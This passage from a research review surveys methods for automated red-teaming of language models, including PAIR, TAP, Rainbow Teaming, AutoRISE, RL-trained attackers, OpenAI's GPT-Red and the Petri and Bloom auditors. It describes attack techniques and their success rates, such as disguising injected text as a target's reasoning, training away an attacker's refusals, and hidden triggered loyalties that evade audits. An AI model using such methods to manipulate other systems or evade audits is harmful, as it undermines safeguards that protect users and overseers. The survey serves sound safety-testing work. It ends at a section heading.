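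The second answer scored 0, but it is still useful because it shows that the target avoided the injury by letting Ana be careful. So in the third opening, the attacker gives her no time to be careful. Ana is on a ladder, the top rung has just snapped, and she is falling towards a stone floor. The target writes that she lands on her wrist and hears it crack, which the judge records as a failure.

A developer would still want to know how often the opening produces a failure. If the assistant submits it 20 more times and the judge records 6 failures, the estimate of $F(x)$ is 30%. The assistant could then restore the rung or replace the stone with a mattress to see which detail matters.

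PAIR's published results are now mostly of historical interest. It succeeded at least once on 88 of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna, an open model, 48 against GPT-4, 4 against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Most successes against Vicuna came in the first or second round. In a separate comparison, removing the instruction to assess improvements lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%. Much of the benefit on this fairly easy target may therefore have come from many fresh starts rather than from refining earlier attempts.

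The average number of queries per success can be misleading because it leaves out failed attempts. In the paper, PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success against an early Claude model, but it succeeded on only 3 of 100 requests. If each of the 97 failures used all 90 queries, PAIR made about 2,900 queries for every success.

### Branching, and keeping a varied collection

Two months later, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the single chain of attempts into a tree. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps:

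1. The attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for the original goal.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers, stopping the search if one succeeds.
4. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts survive to the next round.

The second step saves queries because it doesn't need an answer from the target. If an attacker drifts from trying to get Ana hurt to trying to get her soup spilled, the evaluator can tell from the opening alone.

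Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts of TAP to see what those parts contributed. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests on which each version succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Success rate per request | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching, run up to 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

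Branching made a large difference, even though the version without it could restart 40 times. Without pruning, off-topic prompts could fill all ten places and push out the useful ones, so the method used more queries and still succeeded less often. The last two rows differ by only two requests, too few to mean much. Later researchers build on this loop, and *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

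PAIR and TAP both stop when they find one prompt for one goal. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, wanted a varied collection instead. They stored prompts in a grid, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. For the fiction writer, the grid might have kinds of injury along one side and settings along the other. Each round works as follows:

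1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer stays.

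A burn in a kitchen might become a burn in a workshop, then a fall in a workshop. The method did better with such moves than when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells or started from scratch each time. Comparing answers also leaves room for improvement where a fixed score would already be at its maximum.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts drew an unsafe answer from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as judged by GPT-4. This rate counts only the prompts kept after a long selection process, not every attempt. The grid also limits what the method can find, because its designers choose the categories in advance. The rule of one prompt per cell is easier to change, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that passes a quality threshold.

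### Editing the attack program

In all three methods, people wrote the search procedure and the models only wrote prompts. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, a Microsoft project from April 2026, let a coding agent rewrite the procedure too. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, edits a Python program that decides how to write attacks, which techniques to combine and which target to send them to. It starts with nine known techniques and repeats this cycle:

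1. The agent reads the results of the last run and its own research notes, then suggests why the program succeeded or failed.
2. It edits the program to test that explanation.
3. A fixed test system, which the agent can't edit, runs the new program for five minutes.
4. The system keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise undoes it.
5. The agent records what happened in its notes.

The score is

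$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + v + c + t),$$

where $r$ is the success rate per attempt, $d$ measures how different the attacks are from each other, and $v$ is the share that differ enough from those of the last three cycles. The other two terms are the share of harm categories with at least three successes, $c$, and the share of targets with at least one, $t$. An attempt succeeds if at least two of three judge models call the answer harmful. The first grading instructions counted too many answers that merely discussed a harmful subject. New instructions raised the judges' average precision from 66.5% to 91.3% on answers that people had labelled.

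Gautam and colleagues tested whether editing the program helps by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. The first could change only numerical settings, the second could also add techniques described in words, and the third could change anything in the program. Their average success rates per attempt in the later cycles were 46%, 64% and 79%. The third agent wrote code that combined techniques and chose different ones for different kinds of request. This is good evidence that the freedom to write code was useful, though the test used only one target, which was not especially hard to attack.

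The team also saved 200 successful prompts from a run against four models and tested them on 11 models, alongside seven existing datasets and prompts from another automated method. On the five models that were not used to develop the prompts, the saved prompts had an average success rate of 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best alternative, a dataset called JBDistill-Bench. The headline gain of 17 points is the difference between these averages.

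| Model not used in development | AutoRISE prompts | JBDistill-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% |

Most of the gain comes from GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the models the agent practised on. Without it, the averages would be 28.0% and 19.5%, a gain of 8.5 points. The alternatives were also prompts sent unchanged to each target, so the comparison doesn't show how AutoRISE would do against PAIR or TAP with the same number of live queries.

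A longer run against two harder targets, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, produced a second set of 200 prompts. The starting techniques had succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and nearly all the saved prompts relied on two methods that the agent added. Success rates reached 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini. When the researchers retried individual prompts, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini.

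This is expected when a search saves a prompt after a single success, since some of those successes are lucky. A single trial can also mislead a developer who is testing a fix. If the target fails on an input 30% of the time, a developer who tries that input once after changing the target has a 70% chance of seeing a good answer even if the change did nothing.

### What a larger query budget buys

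AutoRISE's two main runs cost only about $116, more than half of it for the judges, and took 15.4 hours. The first run found 579 successful attacks at about 7 cents each. Successful attacks in the harder run cost about 29 cents each.

Using many more queries can raise the success rate only slightly. *AgenticRed* (2026), which also searches for whole attack systems, compared two such systems on Claude Haiku 4.5. One had a 44% success rate and used 53 queries per success, while the other had a 48% success rate and used 736. The extra four points might matter to a developer preparing a release, but an auditor with a fixed budget could probably test many more goals with the first system.

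Query counts are hard to compare across papers because researchers count different things. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 26.4 queries per success for TAP, 35.3 for PAIR and 7.9 for its own method. These totals include calls to the attacker model but not to the judges. Mehrotra and colleagues count only queries to the target.

Two attackers that send the target the same number of queries can still require different amounts of work. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, notes that each attempt needs one run of the target with any attacker, but attackers differ in how much work they do beforehand. Its own attacker makes one short call to a model, with a list of the last ten failed rewrites and the judge's comments on them. A rival rereads a long library of strategies before each attempt and has to make its attempts one after another. An auditor who pays a lot for each query may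 prefer the rival if it needs fewer attempts, while a developer with its own copy of the target may prefer *AutoPI*'s attacker, which is faster.

Sometimes a tester already has a library of attacks and only needs to decide which to try next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses results from earlier requests to reorder the attacks for later ones. It also counts the resources spent on choosing, which can cancel the savings if the attacks use few resources.

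### Failures that queries may never meet

All of these searches depend on some answers being more promising than others. The attacker used the target's reply to decide to move Ana from the stairs to the ladder, and TAP can choose its ten best prompts only if their scores differ. A failure that occurs only on a narrow trigger may offer no such clues. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that five query techniques never detected a narrowly triggered hidden behaviour until the auditors knew whom it favoured, and then detected it in at most 17% of answers.

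Each of those results came from 30 answers, so the true rate on the same prompts could be nearly 10% even where the result was zero. More answers would narrow that range, but they would not reveal the behaviour if none of the prompts met the condition for it.

Suppose the fiction writer hurts a character only if the opening contains a particular first name and a particular surname. With 1,000 equally likely choices for each, there are a million combinations, and blind sampling needs about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of finding the right one. Refinement would help if the right first name alone made an injury slightly more likely. If the first name alone has no effect, the target gives the same safe ending as before, and even an assistant that can read token probabilities has no reason to keep the name.

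## How is a language model trained to attack another?

A single PAIR search may reveal that a character is more likely to get hurt if she has no time to be careful. But the attacker's weights don't change, so the next search starts without this lesson. Training stores such lessons in the weights. It requires no extra access, because the attacker learns from the target's answers and the judge's scores, but it usually takes far more queries than one search.

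### Four methods from 2022

Perez and colleagues compared four ways to write test questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was another copy of Gopher, and the judge was a smaller classifier that recognised offensive replies.

1. In zero-shot generation, the attacker continues a one-line prompt that begins a list of questions to ask someone. The team collected half a million different questions this way.
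2. In few-shot generation, the prompt also includes five of those questions, chosen with a strong preference for ones that drew offensive replies.
3. In supervised learning, the attacker trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies, which makes it more likely to write similar ones.
4. In reinforcement learning, the attacker starts from the supervised version, writes new questions and receives a reward for each reply.

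The reward was $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when $r$ is 50% and 4.6 when $r$ is 99%. An output without a question mark received a reward of −3. The team also penalised the attacker for diverging from the supervised version's word choices, and tried three strengths of this penalty. Such a penalty helps keep the text natural and discourages the attacker from settling on a single question.

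| Source of the questions | Replies judged offensive | Three-word sequences that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot generation | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
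| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

The attack success rate per attempt, shown in the middle column, rises steadily with training. But the best attacker had mostly learned to ask one kind of question. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, which typically asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

Training was not always necessary. A much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, reached a 13.4% success rate with few-shot generation alone. The team achieved this by strengthening the preference for successful examples, and the questions stayed as varied as before. However, 36% of those questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the trained attacker with a similar success rate. Developers are probably less interested in rude replies to rude questions than in rude replies to polite ones.

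### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drift. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the attacker writes the input $x$, and $\pi_0(x)$ the same probability before training. If the reward is the target's failure probability $F(x)$, the attacker maximises

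$$\sum_x \pi(x)F(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the attacker has moved from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible attacker under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{F(x)/\beta}.$$

The exponential turns small differences in success into large differences in how often the attacker uses an input. Suppose an untrained attacker writes an opening about a broken ladder 0.5% of the time and one about a runaway sledge equally often, and its other openings never lead to an injury. Somebody gets hurt in 30% of the fiction writer's continuations of the ladder story and 28% of its continuations of the sledge story. The best attacker then depends on $\beta$ as follows.

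| $\beta$ | Ladder | Sledge | Openings that never work | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 7% | 84% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 46% | 31% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 88% | 12% | about 0% | 30% |
| 0.002 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0% | 30% |

The attacker hardly improves under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it almost stops using the sledge, even though the sledge works nearly as well as the ladder. It therefore loses most of its variety in gaining the last few points of success.

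Real training can collapse sooner than this calculation suggests, because an attacker learns only from inputs it has tried. If it writes about the ladder first and is rewarded, it will write about ladders more often and may never try the sledge. Hong and colleagues suspect that training collapses partly because the objective favours repetition and partly because nothing in it rewards the attacker for trying something new.

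### Rewards for novelty

The remedy adds two terms to the objective. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being less predictable, and a novelty reward is higher for prompts that differ from everything the attacker wrote earlier in training. Similarity is measured by both shared word sequences and the cosine similarity of embeddings. The entropy bonus alone isn't enough, because an attacker could keep choosing at random among the same ten unrelated prompts. The novelty reward for those prompts shrinks as the attacker repeats them, which pushes it to write new ones.

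In one test, the attacker had to extend film reviews so that GPT-2, a small early model, would continue them with toxic text. The novelty reward increased variety without lowering the success rate. Against models that follow instructions, such as Dolly-7B, it increased both variety and success. An attacker that tries new approaches may find one that works better than its first. Rewarding the attacker for drawing varied replies from the target worked less well, since old prompts can still produce new replies.

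*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports, however, that novelty rewards based on earlier attempts can encourage variety at first but weaken as training continues. Its own method relaxes the demand for maximum success, which gives the attacker more room to vary its prompts. The toy calculation suggests this may be a good trade, because the attacker at $\beta = 0.05$ loses seven points of success but keeps the sledge.

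### Separating the goal from the trick

An attacker can also vary its goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) used a language model to write many goals, each with its own yes/no question for the judge. One harmless goal was to make the target urge its user to exercise daily. If the goals differ and the judge checks each one separately, a single kind of bad answer can't satisfy them all.

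The attacker could still use the same trick for every goal. To prevent this, the team had it attack each goal several times in a row, five in training and ten in testing. Before each new attack, it was given its earlier attacks and whether they had worked, and it received a higher reward if the new attack differed from all of them.

Ordinary similarity is a poor guide here because it mixes the goal with the trick. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for burns, falls and a bedtime-story style. A bedtime story about a burn is $(1,0,1)$ and one about a fall is $(0,1,1)$, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Once the first two coordinates are removed, both become $(0,0,1)$ and their similarity is 1, which shows that the trick was the same. Beutel and colleagues did this with real embeddings by subtracting the part of each attack's embedding that lies in the space spanned by the goals. If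 $s_k$ is what remains of the $k$-th attack, the reward for variety is

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{j<k} \cos(s_j, s_k).$$

They multiplied this by the reward for success, so a novel attack that failed received no reward. The first attack in each series had no earlier ones to differ from, so they rewarded it for staying close to an example attack written for its goal. They also had to penalize length, because the attacker could make its attacks look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

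The table gives averages over ten attempts to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A higher style score means more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Style variety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attack at a time | 89% | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.38 |
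| The same, with the style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

These success rates come from a general moderation classifier that accepted any unsafe answer. By that measure, the attackers in the last three rows seem to keep most of the success, and they also seem to recover much of the variety. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their particular goals, success fell to 15% for the one-attack version and 3% for the versions that made several attacks. The classifier had also supplied half of the success reward during training, and the attackers had largely learned to satisfy it and ignore their goals.

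The results on prompt injection are more convincing, because success was measured only by each goal's own question. An untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, while the trained versions averaged between 32% and 42%. Overall, the trained versions' attacks were about as varied as the untrained attacker's. Success rates varied between training runs, and each version had only three runs, so the differences between the trained versions are not very reliable.

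### What GPT-Red sees and how it tests drafts

Beutel and colleagues told their attacker whether an attack had worked, but not what the target had done. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a later OpenAI attacker that receives much more information. Before writing anything, it usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that it may alter. It can then query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes sees everything the target did after reading the attack, and often the token probabilities too. It never sees the target's weights, so OpenAI calls this black-box access.

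For a harmless example, imagine that a user asks an assistant to summarise a soup recipe from a web page. The attacker may change the page, and its goal is to make the summary mention a lighthouse. It sees the user's request and the original recipe. It then works with two tools, a terminal and a tool for querying the target:

1. It writes a draft of the altered recipe and saves it as a file.
2. It passes the file's location to the query tool, which inserts the draft where the recipe belongs and runs the target.
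3. The tool returns what the target did, along with any token probabilities and comments from judge models.
4. The attacker edits the file and tries again, or submits the draft as its final attack.

Saving the draft as a file lets the attacker change one sentence without rewriting the whole page. The attacker can also write programs that send many queries at once. In one example, the target had to report the first European car brand in a message, and the attacker wanted it to report the second. The attacker's program sent five versions of the message five times each. Four versions produced the wrong brand every time, and the other did so once. These repeats give a rough estimate of $F(x)$ for each version.

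In another example, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the possibilities into groups and working out which group contained the PIN. With ten groups in each round, four rounds are enough to identify one PIN out of 10,000.

OpenAI tested whether this kind of refinement beats independent attempts. An attacker that received no further training tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. With the same number of queries, it succeeded on more test cases when it could revise its drafts than when it made separate attempts and kept any that worked, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR's results had left some doubt about the value of refinement. This is evidence that refinement helps, though the attacker was far more capable than PAIR's.

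### Training attacker and target together

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and the targets, called defenders, train against each other at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task and a defender. The task might be to summarise the soup recipe.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert text and gives the attacker a goal.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the test runs.
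4. The system checks the attack against the rules described earlier.
5. The system inserts the valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender usually earns one for completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender has to complete its task to earn a reward, so it can't simply refuse to read any web page. If it leaves out the lighthouse but summarises the wrong recipe, both the attacker and the defender have failed.

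Self-play also counteracts the collapse that Perez and colleagues saw. A fixed chatbot keeps failing on the question about invisibility, so the attacker can keep using it. A defender that is still learning eventually stops failing, and the attacker has to find something else. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate drop whenever the defender learned to resist a trick, then recover as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, including old ones, so they had apparently kept their earlier skills. Attackers that trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

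In OpenAI's preliminary runs, attackers trained through self-play against one defender often still settled on a narrow class of tricks. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged the attacker to find each one's weaknesses.

OpenAI trained an early version of its attacker against nine frozen defenders, which did not learn during the run. Researchers then tried the attacks that had succeeded on each defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed, which OpenAI interprets as a sign that the attacker had adapted to each model. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the original successes may have been lucky, like some of AutoRISE's saved prompts. Repeating each attack on its original target would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

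### How good GPT-Red is at attacking

The final attacker started from the weights of GPT-5.5. OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into the run to preserve the model's other abilities, such as following instructions. Early in training, the attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to disguise planted text as the target's own reasoning, which often led the target to act on it. Other researchers discovered this trick independently at about the same time.

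OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. It removed the competitors' attacks, asked models to write new ones, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans without querying the target and did considerably better with queries. GPT-Red did best, and it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, so its advantage did not come only from making more of them.

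A second test used ten tasks in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 performed similarly on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent, after practising on a simulation.

OpenAI warns that the competition result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate. GPT-Red also had less training on images, on conversations with several messages, and on jailbreaks. Its main strength is therefore prompt injection, and the results provide much less evidence about whether it could get a chatbot to give dangerous advice.

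The claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is less well supported than the claim that they succeed. OpenAI bases it largely on reading examples, which is reasonable but hard to compare with the measures in earlier work. OpenAI also tested its own system against its own models, and it has a commercial interest in a good result, partly because it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Independent groups would need access to GPT-Red, or to a similar attacker, to check the results.

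### Smaller attackers from other groups

Researchers with much less computing power have trained successful attackers too. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the method reinforces the attempt in proportion to

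$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If four openings for the fiction writer earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one gets a value of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four earn 0, the attacker learns nothing from the group because none did better than the rest.

A judge model scored how harmful and detailed the target's answer was, and separately scored how well the attacker's prompt pursued the goal. The second score gave the attacker partial credit to learn from when every attack failed.

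The best attacker, based on Qwen2.5-14B, could send up to five messages and read the target's reply to each. It succeeded on about 90% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1, the model it was trained against, and on 82–93% against three smaller models not used in its training. The HarmBench classifier judged the answers, and the false alarms that Gao measured may have raised these rates somewhat.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers and defenders together, updating them in turn. When both started without preparation, the defender soon dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

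Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers still ended up using only a few ways of framing a request. They tried two published methods meant to keep a model's token choices varied. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices varied but didn't change the strategy the attacker used most, since an attacker can reword the same story in thousands of ways. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead, much as Beutel and colleagues rewarded new styles.

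In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Delaware trained a far smaller attacker, which replaces a few words or parts of words in an existing prompt. It has about 110 million parameters, and training changes only 0.6 million of them. To save money, the team trained it against Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and then used it on chat models, relying on its attacks to transfer.

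The table converts their results into success rates per prompt. PAIR serves as a comparison.

| Target | Judge | Trained attacker | Untrained attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard | 18.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI moderation | 19.0% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama Guard | 88.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI moderation | 58.0% | 38.5% | 60.0% |
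| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard | 7.4% | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI moderation | 16.0% | 15.6% | 3.0% |

Training helped in all six rows, but in five of them the gain was about five points or less, with standard errors of roughly three to four points. Most of the success came from searching for words to replace, which the untrained attacker could also do. On GPT-5.4-mini, PAIR was three times as successful as the trained attacker according to one judge and less than a fifth as successful according to the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets were small and that the altered prompts did not have to be grammatical.

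### Can a safety-trained model be the attacker?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to help attack another model. Beutel and colleagues avoided this by starting from a model that followed instructions but had no safety training. OpenAI used a similar internal model as the attacker in some of its smaller GPT-Red experiments.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that safety-trained models that reason before they answer often recognised the task as adversarial and refused it. One such model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded on almost none of the test requests before training. They added a reward for reasoning that was brief and committed to the goal, and the model stopped refusing after around ten training steps. It eventually succeeded on 71% of HarmBench requests with a single message.

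The same study tested starting with a model whose refusals had already been removed. It had different versions of Qwen2.5-14B attack GPT-4.1 under the same instructions. The table gives their success rates per request on HarmBench.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | One message | Up to five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety-trained model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained as an attacker | 79.5% | 91.0% |

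Removing the model's refusals made it slightly worse at attacking here. A model that is willing to attack still has to learn what works on the target. Other uncensored models, including a version of GPT-4o, did worse still, although all of these attackers except GPT-4o were fairly small.

A safety-trained model can sometimes attack well without further training, as GPT-5.5 did, at least when the task is prompt injection. The attacker may be less likely to refuse this task than a jailbreak, because it may only have to plant an instruction in a web page and does not have to ask for anything dangerous. For jailbreaks, a developer would be wise to check how many of the attacker's failures are refusals to write the attack, since those failures are not evidence of how safe the target is.

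## What does a description of the target's training add?

PAIR, TAP and GPT-Red get information about a target mainly from its answers. A developer can also describe the target to the assistant. People often call any such description a training description, but it can cover three different kinds of information.

| What the description covers | Example for the fiction writer | What the assistant might work out |
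|---|---|---|
| The training: data, method and architecture | It began as an open model, and its developers tuned it on 5,000 stories in which every injury came from a fight or a weapon | Which dangers the target has rarely met |
| The intended behaviour: a specification or constitution | No character gets hurt, and the new sentence must say what happens next without contradicting the opening | Which openings make the rules conflict |
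| The deployed system: tools, instructions and users | Pupils submit openings on a school website, which rejects any that mention weapons | Which openings can reach the target |

An assistant can use a description of the target's training to guess where the target is weak, or to build or choose another model to practise on. If it has the training data itself, it can also look up what the developers taught the target.

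### Looking for rules that conflict

OpenAI publishes the intended behaviour of its models as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. The simplest way to use such a document is to test one statement at a time. In *SpecEval* (2025), a test-making model invents scenarios for each statement, turns them into prompts and rates from 1 to 5 how well each prompt tests the statement. A judge then decides whether the target's answer complies. OpenAI has its own tests for the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026).

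Testing each rule separately misses cases where the target can't follow two reasonable rules at once. The fiction writer must keep everyone safe and say what happens next without contradicting the opening. If Ana is already falling towards a stone floor, with nothing to hold on to or break her fall, the target has to break one of the rules.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the Model Spec for such conflicts without querying any target. They split the text into 405 rules, each with a condition and a requirement the model must meet when that condition holds. They kept the rules in ordinary language because translating them into formal logic tends to lose the difference between "may", "should" and "must". They then sorted the rules into 32 groups by topic and authority. Each group contains only rules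 of equal authority, because the Model Spec already defines which rule takes precedence when their authority differs.

Claude Opus 5 examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, then explain why no answer could satisfy both and why nothing else in the document resolves the problem. It reported 13 conflicts, and human reviewers confirmed five of them.

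In one of the five cases, a user asks for a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. The model should clearly state that such violations of human rights are wrong under one rule, but help with creative work without imposing a point of view under another. In another case, a user submits broken code and asks the model to add comments and reply with only the code. The model should leave everything else unchanged, but it should also return code that runs.

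Simpler methods did much worse than five out of 13. When the same model received the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16 conflicts and none were real, often because it had overlooked a nearby exception. When it received the groups but didn't have to justify its reports in the same way, it reported 221 conflicts, of which three were real. An assistant therefore needs help to make good use of a long description. It may also need a disguised copy, because commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth until Xie and colleagues replaced the names of the company and its models.

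If two rules conflict on an input and a judge applies both strictly, every possible answer is a failure, so $F(x) = 1$ for any target, however well trained. The input has exposed a fault in the rules, which the developer should repair before attributing the failure to the model.

Conflicts might still lead an assistant to real failures, because a target that received contradictory lessons may behave unpredictably on related requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that force a choice between two of these values. One request is for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

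Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the spread of these scores. They then had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, and counted an answer as a problem if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests (1,000 sampled from each set) | At least one of the five models had a problem | All five had a problem |
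|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement between models is a useful clue, but finding it takes many queries. The requests came from a list of values rather than the Model Spec, so the result doesn't show what an attacker gains by reading a specification. Some of the recorded problems may be disputes about what the rules mean, since any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Xie and colleagues add that models can disagree because they were trained differently, and can agree by chance on how to handle a real conflict.

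### Turning a written idea into a conversation

A description may suggest that the fiction writer is careless about household accidents, but a red-teamer still needs an input to test this idea. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditor that supplied the transcripts for AuditBench, turns such ideas into conversations. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short brief on the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the target's surroundings.

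Anthropic's auditor can set the target's instructions, send messages, invent tools and make up their results, or prefill an answer. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript on 36 default measures, such as whether the target deceived the user.

A seed for the fiction writer might tell the auditor to pose as a teacher who needs a calm kitchen story, then add heat, hurry and clutter. If the target has Ana put her soup down on a table, the auditor can go back, remove the table from the opening and resubmit it, and the target will have no memory of the first attempt.

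Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Petri worked best with specific, concrete seeds, because the models of the time were not particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch but were better at varying an existing seed. This suggests that a description of the target's training could supply the specific ideas that the auditor lacks. Anthropic based its finding about seeds on experience, not a controlled test, and newer models may need less help.

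Petri started with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures meant to make it harder for targets to notice they are being tested. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version developed with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, has more than 170 seeds. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

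Petri is meant for exploring, while Bloom measures how often a known behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and explains how the behaviour might arise.
2. It invents detailed scenarios, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the target.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and any tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
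4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

The main result is the attack success rate per attempt, measured as the share of conversations that score at least 7. Bloom can't go back and steer a conversation as Petri can, because that would make targets harder to compare.

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude with secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom received a description of each oddity but not the instructions. It clearly separated nine of the ten from the ordinary model. The exception was the version told to promote itself, which the ordinary model did about as often. Adding example transcripts made no noticeable difference.

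For simple behaviours like these, a good description can make examples unnecessary. But Bloom was given the exact behaviour to look for. A description of Claude's training would not have identified that behaviour, so the assistant would first have had to guess it.

### Practising on a stand-in

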